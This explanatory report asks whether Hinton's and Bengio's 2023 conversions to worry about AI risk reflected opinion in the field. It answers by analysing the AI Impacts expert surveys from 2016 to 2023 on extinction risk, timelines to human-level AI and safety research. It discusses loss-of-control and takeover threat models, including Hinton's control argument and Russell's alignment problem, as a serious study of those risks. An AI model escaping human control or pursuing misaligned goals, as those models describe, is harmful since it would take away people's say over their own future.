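# Did famous AI researchers' changes of mind about AI risk track opinion in the field?

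## The changes of mind in 2023 and what they were taken to show

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for decades about whether machines more capable than people would be dangerous. The gravest worry is that people would lose control of such machines and humanity would die out or permanently lose its say over its own future. Few of the field's leading figures used to treat this as urgent, but in the first half of 2023 several announced that they now did. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and other chatbots.

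In this report, a "conversion" is a well-known researcher's publicly announced change from little worry about catastrophic AI risk to serious worry. Many people took the conversions of 2023 as evidence about the whole field, reasoning that if its founders had changed their minds, their colleagues probably had too, or soon would. Surveys can test that guess. Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has run several waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to researchers who publish at leading machine learning and AI venues. "The field" here means those researchers.

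Any test of whether these researchers' changes of mind tracked opinion in the field has to start from what they changed their minds about. A person's worry about AI depends on two separate estimates, how soon machines will match people and how likely things are to go badly once they do. Someone who moves the date from 2080 to 2035 may become very frightened without thinking the machines any more dangerous.

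### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 Hinton, who already worked at Google, gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he told a group there that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He also placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control such an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things had no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. So eight years before he changed his mind, he already doubted that people could stay in control of AI, but he thought the problem was at least half a century away.

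In 2023 Hinton changed his mind about how soon general-purpose AI might arrive. He told Time magazine that during February he had a "slow eureka moment" and came to think that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that part of his reason was that many copies of one model can share whatever any of them learns. A month later, in the interview transcribed in *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 years or less, and would not completely rule out five. On the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he would say only that it was "not inconceivable". The person who posted the transcript could not tell from this whether Hinton put the chance above 1%.

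*A warning from the godfathers of AI* (Lambert, 2023) dates Hinton's resignation from Google to 31 March. The New York Times made it public on 1 May. In an interview that same day for The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he said he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction and now saw "a significant chance" of it. He did not want to give a number, but when pressed he borrowed Pascal's idea that a person who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50 percent. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes another interview, in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, a statement about capability and timing.

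There is no figure for Hinton's estimate of the risk from before 2023 to compare with his later ones, which show no trend. In May 2023 he gave 50 percent, as a way of saying that he didn't know. In February 2024 he told the Financial Times that 10 percent within 20 years would be reasonable. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he was giving 10–20 percent, and had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Meanwhile, his timeline kept shortening. In April 2025, Fortune reported, he thought human-like general AI could arrive in 10 years or less. The well-documented part of Hinton's change of mind is therefore about when such AI might arrive. His sense of the danger also became far more vivid, but his argument about control was much the same in 2023 as in 2015. It even used the same example of a baby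 controlling its mother, the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

### Yoshua Bengio

AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes a 2018 book of interviews in which Bengio was asked about warnings of a runaway superintelligence. He said he was not concerned, that it was fine for some people to study the question, and that "those kinds of scenarios are not realistic" given how researchers then built AI.

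In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument intellectually but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, then showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently without any new principle. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

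In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it at first, and it had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," he wrote in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. He told Time that he and Geoffrey Hinton had independently reached much the same conclusion.

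Bengio changed his mind about how badly things could go, as well as about timing. After he began reading about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He also came to take seriously the risk of malicious people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which he had hardly considered before. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, he gave a formula that combines four probabilities into a chance of catastrophe. He suggested taking the values from, for example, a poll of experts, but warned that the experts would need backgrounds in more than AI.

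### Hofstadter, and some who did not move

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is a lesser case because he is outside the field as defined here. His change was the most emotional of the three. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, he said he used to think it would take hundreds of years before anything came close to a human mind, but part of him now thought five years and part of him thought 20. Again, the shorter timeline explains most of the change. He said the goal had seemed so far off that he "wasn't worried about it". He called the end of humanity "certainly conceivable", but dwelt on a future in which machines eclipse people, who become to machines what cockroaches are to people. He traced his doubts back about 20 years, well before ChatGPT, to a series of systems that did things he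 had thought computers could not do.

LeCun, the third Turing laureate, did not change his mind. In March 2023 he wrote that people had "ridiculously overblown" the problem of aligning AI with human aims, and in 2026 Axios still quoted him as rating AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some of the eminent people worried about AI in 2023 had only recently come to that view, but others had long held it. Russell had been making his argument for years, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why advanced AI could not destroy humanity.

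### The bellwether claim

A bellwether is a person whose change of view reliably signals or precedes the same change in a larger group. The bellwether claim about 2023 is that researchers across the field became markedly more worried about catastrophic AI risk at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio, or soon afterwards, and that the two men's changes of mind were a sign of it.

Matuschak (2023), in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, a page of working notes from that July, concludes that the fear is "fairly widespread among serious practitioners". The evidence on the page is the pause letter and the views of Bengio, Hinton, Hofstadter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long been worried. This is a claim about how common worry was, and it could have been true even if nobody had changed their mind. News reports put more emphasis on change. O'Brien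 (2023), in the Associated Press report *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, presented Hinton and Bengio as part of a wave, though the same headline added that not everyone found the situation so dire. The article quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, who called the fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

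Bengio said in an interview for University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* that opinion has undergone "a radical shift" since 2023 among the public, people in power and "even researchers". He was well placed to notice such a shift, but in his essay of August 2023 he described his old reasons for dismissing the risk as still "commonly held in the AI community" and wondered why his colleagues disagreed so strongly. If he was right in August, the field had not followed him by then.

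There is still a reasonable case for listening to famous researchers. AI Impacts notes that prominent developers often understand the technology best and may know of work that outsiders have not seen, but it acknowledges that surveys represent the field better. Surveys also include researchers whom journalists do not interview.

### The surveys on either side

By luck, AI Impacts ran one wave of its survey before the conversions and another after them.

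| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts runs the 2022 wave of ESPAI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Hinton has his "slow eureka moment" |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Bengio signs the pause letter; CBS publishes its Hinton interview |
| 1 May 2023 | The New York Times reports Hinton's departure from Google |
| 30 May 2023 | Hinton and Bengio sign a one-sentence statement that makes the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
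| June 2023 | Hofstadter's interview appears |
| August 2023 | Bengio publishes his account of his change of mind |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts runs the 2023 wave of ESPAI |

The warnings were still continuing when the second wave went out in October 2023. That month, Hinton predicted on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI would outsmart people (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two waves, so a rise in worry from one to the other would not show that researchers were following Hinton, because they might have been reacting to the same chatbots he was.

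The results use three statistics. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 13.6%, most of which comes from the 50% answer. The share at or above a threshold is the percentage of people who gave that answer or a higher one. For a threshold of 10%, that is two of the five, or 40%.

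If the researcher at 10% moves to 60%, the mean rises to 23.6%, while the median and the share do not change. If instead only the middle researcher moves, from 5% to 10%, the mean rises slightly, to 14.6%, but the median doubles and the share rises to 60%. A few dramatic changes of mind can therefore raise the mean on their own, so the median and the share are better evidence of whether the typical researcher moved.

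Who answers also matters. In a repeated cross-section, surveyors put the same questions to a fresh sample each time, while in a panel they go back to the same people. If one researcher rises from 2% to 10% and another falls from 10% to 2%, two cross-sections that happened to include both would look identical, but a panel would show that both had changed their minds. Cross-sections can also suggest a change of opinion when no individual has changed, because the second sample may contain more worried people than the first.

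### Three accounts of 2023

If opinion in the field moved with that of famous researchers, estimates of the risk of catastrophe should be clearly higher in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. Both the median and the share of researchers who give the risk a substantial chance should rise, since a few researchers who changed their minds could raise the mean on their own. In a panel survey spanning the same months, more people should raise their estimates than lower them.

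Another possibility is that the famous researchers' changes of mind drew journalists, governments and the public to a worry that a minority of researchers had long held, while opinion in the field stayed the same. If so, the two survey waves should give about the same answers on catastrophe, apart from sampling variation, while news coverage and signatures on public statements rise steeply. Bengio's remark to University Affairs that many people had already been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged" fits this account better than it fits his talk of a radical shift. Researchers who hid their worry from colleagues may still have admitted it in a questionnaire, in which case it would already appear in the 2022 answers.

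The remaining possibility is that opinion in the field did change, but on a different question or at another time. That question could well be when advanced AI will arrive, since much of Hinton's and Hofstadter's alarm was about how soon it might come. ESPAI respondents are asked when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately how likely it is that HLMI's long-run effect will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad effect at 10%, and raises her estimate that HLMI will exist by 2043 from 20% to 60%. The chance she sees of HLMI arriving by 2043 and turning out extremely badly has tripled, from 2% to 6%, so she has good reason to be more frightened. But her answer on HLMI's long-run effect is still 10%. If the field reacted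 to ChatGPT as she did, the 2023 survey should show earlier dates for HLMI and an unchanged estimate of disaster.

Opinion may also have shifted at another time. The New Yorker described a shift among AI researchers in 2015, after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had produced a string of unexpected successes. A closed meeting in Puerto Rico that year led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Most of them still spent their time on nearer-term problems such as privacy and unemployment, but questions that had seemed fanciful seven years earlier had begun to seem worth asking. The shift could also have come after October 2023, as more capable systems appeared and, by 2026, researchers inside the AI companies began to issue warnings of their own. In either case, the 2022 and 2023 survey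 waves would look much alike, as they would if only attention had changed. Telling these cases apart requires the 2016 wave and any answers researchers have given since 2023.

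## Estimates of extinction risk in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published the results of the first three waves. In each of those three, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but none of the median estimates for catastrophe changed from one wave to the other. On the oldest question, the mean estimate and the share of worried researchers both fell.

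### How AI Impacts ran the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added a third, ICLR, along with the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from October 2025, gives the numbers for the two later waves. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors because it was sharing its address list with another survey team. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could find. It had addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 worked. Of the people it reached, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts'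 *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Katja Grace, who has led every wave, offered most people money to take part in the later ones. In 2022 she experimented with the amount and settled on $50 for the final round, according to her post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). In 2023 her team promised $50 to one of two random groups of 1,003 people and nothing to the other. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey took a typical respondent about 16 minutes.

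AI Impacts offered money to attract people with no special interest in the subject, and it wrote the invitation with a similar aim. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

These precautions matter because people who choose to engage with AI risk can have very different views from researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which included an adapted version of one of ESPAI's extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers in 2023. Changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably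 comes from who chose to attend.

### What the survey asked about catastrophe

Every published wave has included the extremely bad outcome question. In it, respondents suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them come "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

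The 2016 question mentions extinction only as an example, so a respondent who answers 10% might be thinking of a permanent dictatorship. In 2022 AI Impacts therefore added two questions that name the outcome. In the broad version, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the loss-of-control version, they estimate the probability of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the broad one.

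Each respondent saw at most one version, which the survey software picked at random. In 2023 about half of respondents got the broad version and a quarter got each of the others. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

Even these questions do not measure the risk of extinction alone. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

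In the table of results, the figures for the extinction questions come from an earlier version of the article, a preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A dash means that neither version gives a figure.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Extremely bad outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
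| Extremely bad outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction, broad version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Extinction, broad version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction, loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Extinction, loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the table, the loss-of-control version of the question got higher answers than the broad version. It should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 points higher, which is more than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story can seem more likely than the general case that contains it.

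In 2023 the mean estimate was 9% for extremely bad outcomes but between 14% and 19% for extinction or disempowerment, even though extinction is itself an extremely bad outcome. Nearly all respondents answered both kinds of question. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five categories give the last one less than they would if they considered it alone.

Wording alone can therefore change the mean by up to ten points, so no one should treat any single figure as the field's true estimate. The figures are more useful for measuring change, because AI Impacts kept the wording of the repeated questions almost identical across surveys.

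### The spread behind the median

The 5% median is the middle estimate of the risk, not the share of researchers who were worried. When asked in 2023 for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. One in ten respondents gave at least 25%. At most 36% answered zero, since 64% put some probability on both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

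Answers to the extinction questions were more spread out. On the broad version, the middle half of the answers in 2023 covered a range of 19 percentage points. No answer could be below zero, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of those who got the loss-of-control version answered 29% or more. These high answers pull the means well above the medians.

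In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

The median is also a coarse measure here, because people like round numbers. Most of the 20% of respondents who gave between 5% and 10% presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle answer is one of these, and it reaches 10% only when more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. This is why the loss-of-control version has a median of 10% and the broad version only 5%, even though the shares answering 10% or more differed by just four points (51% and 47%).

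Answers could therefore have changed a good deal while the median stayed at 5%. In 2022, however, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more on the extremely bad outcome question, so a small rise in worry would have raised the median. The shares and means are needed to see what happened.

In the 2023 survey, highly cited and experienced researchers were no more likely than respondents as a whole to give high estimates. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their current field. Hinton and Bengio were not typical of the senior researchers who answered the survey.

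Some other groups differed on the extinction questions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that this second difference is hard to interpret, since thinking about AI risk may cause worry or result from it. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median, 5%.

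### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Answers to the extinction questions barely changed. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the broad version and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version. Both medians stayed the same, as did the width of the middle half of the answers.

Only 311 people answered either version in 2022, so these comparisons have wide margins. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for the change in the mean is –3.3 to +4.3 points for the broad version and –5.6 to +3.4 points for the loss-of-control version. Because different people answered the two versions, the results can be combined, giving an estimated change of –0.2 points with a narrower interval of –3.0 to +2.7. A modest rise is therefore possible, but the average estimate among the people who answered almost certainly did not increase by five points.

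Answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes did change between 2022 and 2023, but in the opposite direction from Hinton's and Bengio's views. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, sampling error alone would very rarely produce a ten-point fall in that share.

The mean probability for the extremely good outcome also fell, from 24% to 23%, so researchers had not simply become more optimistic. The means for the three middle categories rose, from 26% to 29% for "on balance good", from 18% to 21% for "more or less neutral", and from 17% to 18% for "on balance bad". Respondents in 2023 gave less extreme answers, mainly because they assigned less probability to the worst outcome.

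One possible explanation for this is the wider range of venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, but their detailed comparison covers forecast dates, not estimates of catastrophe. Another is that AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Half of that year's respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before they saw any mention of extinction, which may have affected what they counted as an extremely bad outcome.

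Respondents who quit partway could matter more. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and just 559 of the 738 answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. If the other 179 would all have given less than 10%, the share at 10% or more in 2022 would have been 36% rather than 48%, and the fall would disappear. They probably would not all have answered that way, but if they tended to be less worried than those who answered, their absence could explain part of the drop.

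The answers to the extinction questions are another reason not to read too much into the fall. If researchers had become much less worried, those answers should have fallen too, but they barely moved. The safest reading is that estimates of catastrophe stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2023, with one unexplained fall and no sign of a rise.

### What changed between 2016 and 2022

A larger shift towards pessimism came earlier, between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and was still 10% in 2023.

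The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% at both the start and the end of the period, even though this group grew. It may have changed in between, since a separate survey in 2019 of authors at the same two conferences found a median of 2%.

The published figures suggest that the most worried group grew in the years before ChatGPT but did not grow noticeably in the year after it. In 2022, 9% of respondents put the risk at 50% or more. In 2023, one in ten put it at 25% or more, so the share at 50% or more cannot have been much above 9% and was probably lower.

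### What the comparison does to the three accounts

Estimates of catastrophe did not show the clear rise that would be expected if the bellwether claim were true. The share of researchers giving at least 10% on the extremely bad outcome question fell from 48%. If one researcher in ten had moved from below 10% to above it, the share would have risen to 58%, and the median would have risen too.

Even the assumptions about missing answers that most favour a rise do not produce a clear one. If everyone who skipped the question in 2022 was unworried and everyone who skipped it in 2023 was worried, the share went from 36% to 40%. There could still have been a clear rise if the people who never answered the survey, more than four in five of those invited in each wave, became more worried while those who did answer stayed the same.

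The survey's mean would be nearly the same whether or not the famous researchers took part, because one person's answer can change a mean of 2,704 answers by no more than about 0.04 percentage points. Bengio is on the list of 2023 respondents who agreed to let Grace and colleagues print their names.

The figures fit better with the possibility that the famous researchers drew attention to a worry that others already had, though the worry was more common than that account supposes. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, nearly half of ESPAI's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Hinton's figure in February 2024 was 10% within 20 years. The two questions differ, and Hinton's has a deadline, but his public change of mind seems to have brought him to about the middle of the field or a little above it. Risk estimates that stayed level cannot show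 that attention rose, so that claim needs evidence from outside the survey.

Opinion may also have shifted on another question or at another time. Only one of these questions sets a deadline, so answers to the others wouldn't reflect alarm that came purely from shorter timelines, and respondents did bring their forecasts for HLMI forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The growth of the most worried group between 2016 and 2022 could be an earlier shift, but those two ESPAI surveys were six years apart, so we can't tell when in that period it happened.

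The totals stayed level, but individual researchers may still have changed their minds, since a repeated cross-section doesn't follow the same people over time. Even so, Hinton and Bengio's changes of mind would not have signaled a shift in the field, because for every colleague who followed them, another would have moved the opposite way.

### The unpublished 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024 but has not published the results, which could show whether researchers changed their minds more slowly than their famous colleagues. On 30 July 2025, Grace told a forum user looking for newer figures that the results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). After the journal article on the 2023 wave came out that October, AI Impacts wrote in its FAQ that they were still "coming soon". The March 2026 paper on the Harvard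 event also used the 2023 wave for its comparison with AI researchers.

The published series therefore ends in October 2023, about five months after Hinton's departure from Google became public. Those respondents had seen GPT-4 but not the far more capable systems that followed, and their answers are now more than three years old. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. However, support for a slowdown is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it whether they put the risk of extinction at 5% or 50%.

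## What did change in the same surveys

ESPAI respondents did change their answers to other questions. Between 2016 and 2022, many more of them came to think that AI safety deserved extra work. Between 2022 and 2023, they brought forward their forecasts of when machines would match people. Only the change in forecasts falls in the period when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

### Earlier dates for human-level machines

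In 2016 and 2022, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents a similar question about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The table shows the forecasts from the preprint by Grace and colleagues, with the number of answers in brackets.

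| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 (259) | 2029 (461) | 2027 (1,714) |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 (259) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 (97) | 2050 (202) | 2037 (774) |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 (97) | 2164 (202) | 2116 (774) |

Part of the 48-year fall in the forecast for occupations reversed an earlier rise. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast had moved 26 years later, based on fairly few answers. The 2023 date is 22 years earlier than the 2016 one.

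Forecasts for narrower abilities moved much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 wave and found that 15 had moved later. Forecasts changed most for when machines could do everything and when they could do the respondents' own jobs. The date for automating AI research moved 25 years earlier, according to AI Impacts.

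The forecasts shifted sometime between 3 August 2022, when one wave closed, and October 2023, when the next opened. ESPAI can't separate the effect of the famous warnings from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### How individual answers become a date

Half the respondents say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and uses the curve to estimate that person's chance of HLMI by any given year.

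The group forecast is the average of these curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI arriving by year t, the group's probability for N people is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N. The published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%.

2047 is the year by which the researchers' average probability for HLMI reaches 50%, not the year a typical researcher expects it. Four researchers would average 50% if two were certain that HLMI will exist by then and two were certain that it will not, or if all four thought the odds were even.

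The form of the question also affects the forecast date. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. But even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift doesn't depend on which form AI Impacts used.

The change is also too large to be due to chance. Among people who named years, Grace and colleagues compared the average waits after trimming the most extreme answers. The wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For occupations it was 37.5 years shorter, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62 years. The venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 probably didn't cause the change, since researchers who published there gave similar dates to the others.

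### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

In every published wave, the forecast date for automating all occupations has been more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI. It should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent who named years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of automating all occupations within 90. By 2023 both medians had fallen by 20 years, to 20 and 70, so the gap was still 50 years.

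Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the two sets of questions differ in ways that could matter. Only people who forecast HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about such a job, they may well have given a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only whether it would be feasible.

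Because wording has such a large effect, neither 2047 nor 2116 is a reliable estimate of when researchers expect human-level machines. The direction of change between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, since both dates moved earlier.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Writers who quote only one of the two dates usually choose the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 results. Thirteen gave neither forecast, and of the seven that gave at least one, six gave only the HLMI forecast.

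He therefore combined the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, into one forecast. He also replaced the average probability in each year with the median, and fitted each person's answers with a more flexible curve that passes exactly through all three points. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

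The flexible curves made almost no difference, but using the median instead of the average did, because a few people with high probabilities can pull up the average for early years and a few with low probabilities can hold it down for late ones. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it mainly for convenience. He most strongly recommends showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

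The reanalysis covers only the 2023 wave, so it changes the forecast date but provides little evidence about whether forecasts moved between waves. Comparing its date of 2073 with the 2022 wave's 2060 would wrongly suggest that researchers had come to expect human-level machines later. Under the original method, the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier, so a combined date would very probably have moved earlier too.

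### Safety research and the alignment problem

In all three published waves, respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The survey defines this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, rather than at making them more capable.

Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about the alignment problem. Russell argues that an AI system may pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about, and that a very capable one may sacrifice that thing completely to achieve the goal. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Respondents then said how important the problem is and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

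The figures in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the AI Impacts page on the 2023 survey.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Society should prioritise it much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
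| Alignment is a very important problem, or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Alignment is among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Working on it today is more valuable than working on other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Working on it today is less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| It is harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The 2016 figures for safety research are those AI Impacts reported in 2022. The original article reports 48% for "more" and "much more" combined and 12% for "much more" alone, but the pattern is the same.

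Support for prioritising safety research rose by 20 points between the first wave and the 2022 wave, then by one point between 2022 and 2023. Even with only 100 answers in each wave, chance would rarely produce a gap of 20 points. The 2022 wave closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither the chatbot nor the famous researchers' changes of mind can have caused the 20-point rise. More than two thirds of survey respondents already wanted more safety research when Hinton and Bengio announced their worry.

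After 2022, fewer respondents placed alignment among the most important problems in the field, but fewer also thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Some of the more extreme answers became less common, as they did on the question about HLMI's long-run effect.

Support for safety research is limited evidence of fear, because the question's examples included making machine learning easier for people to interpret and working out policies to spread the benefits of AI. A person can want more of either without expecting a catastrophe. Respondents also compared what they wanted with what society was already doing. If safety research grew between 2022 and 2023, someone who answered "more" both times may have wanted a higher level the second time. Concern could therefore have grown somewhat even though the figure stayed at 70%.

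### Questions from 2023 alone

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The largest share, 86%, thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The next largest shares were for large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%). For each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30% chose substantial or extreme concern.

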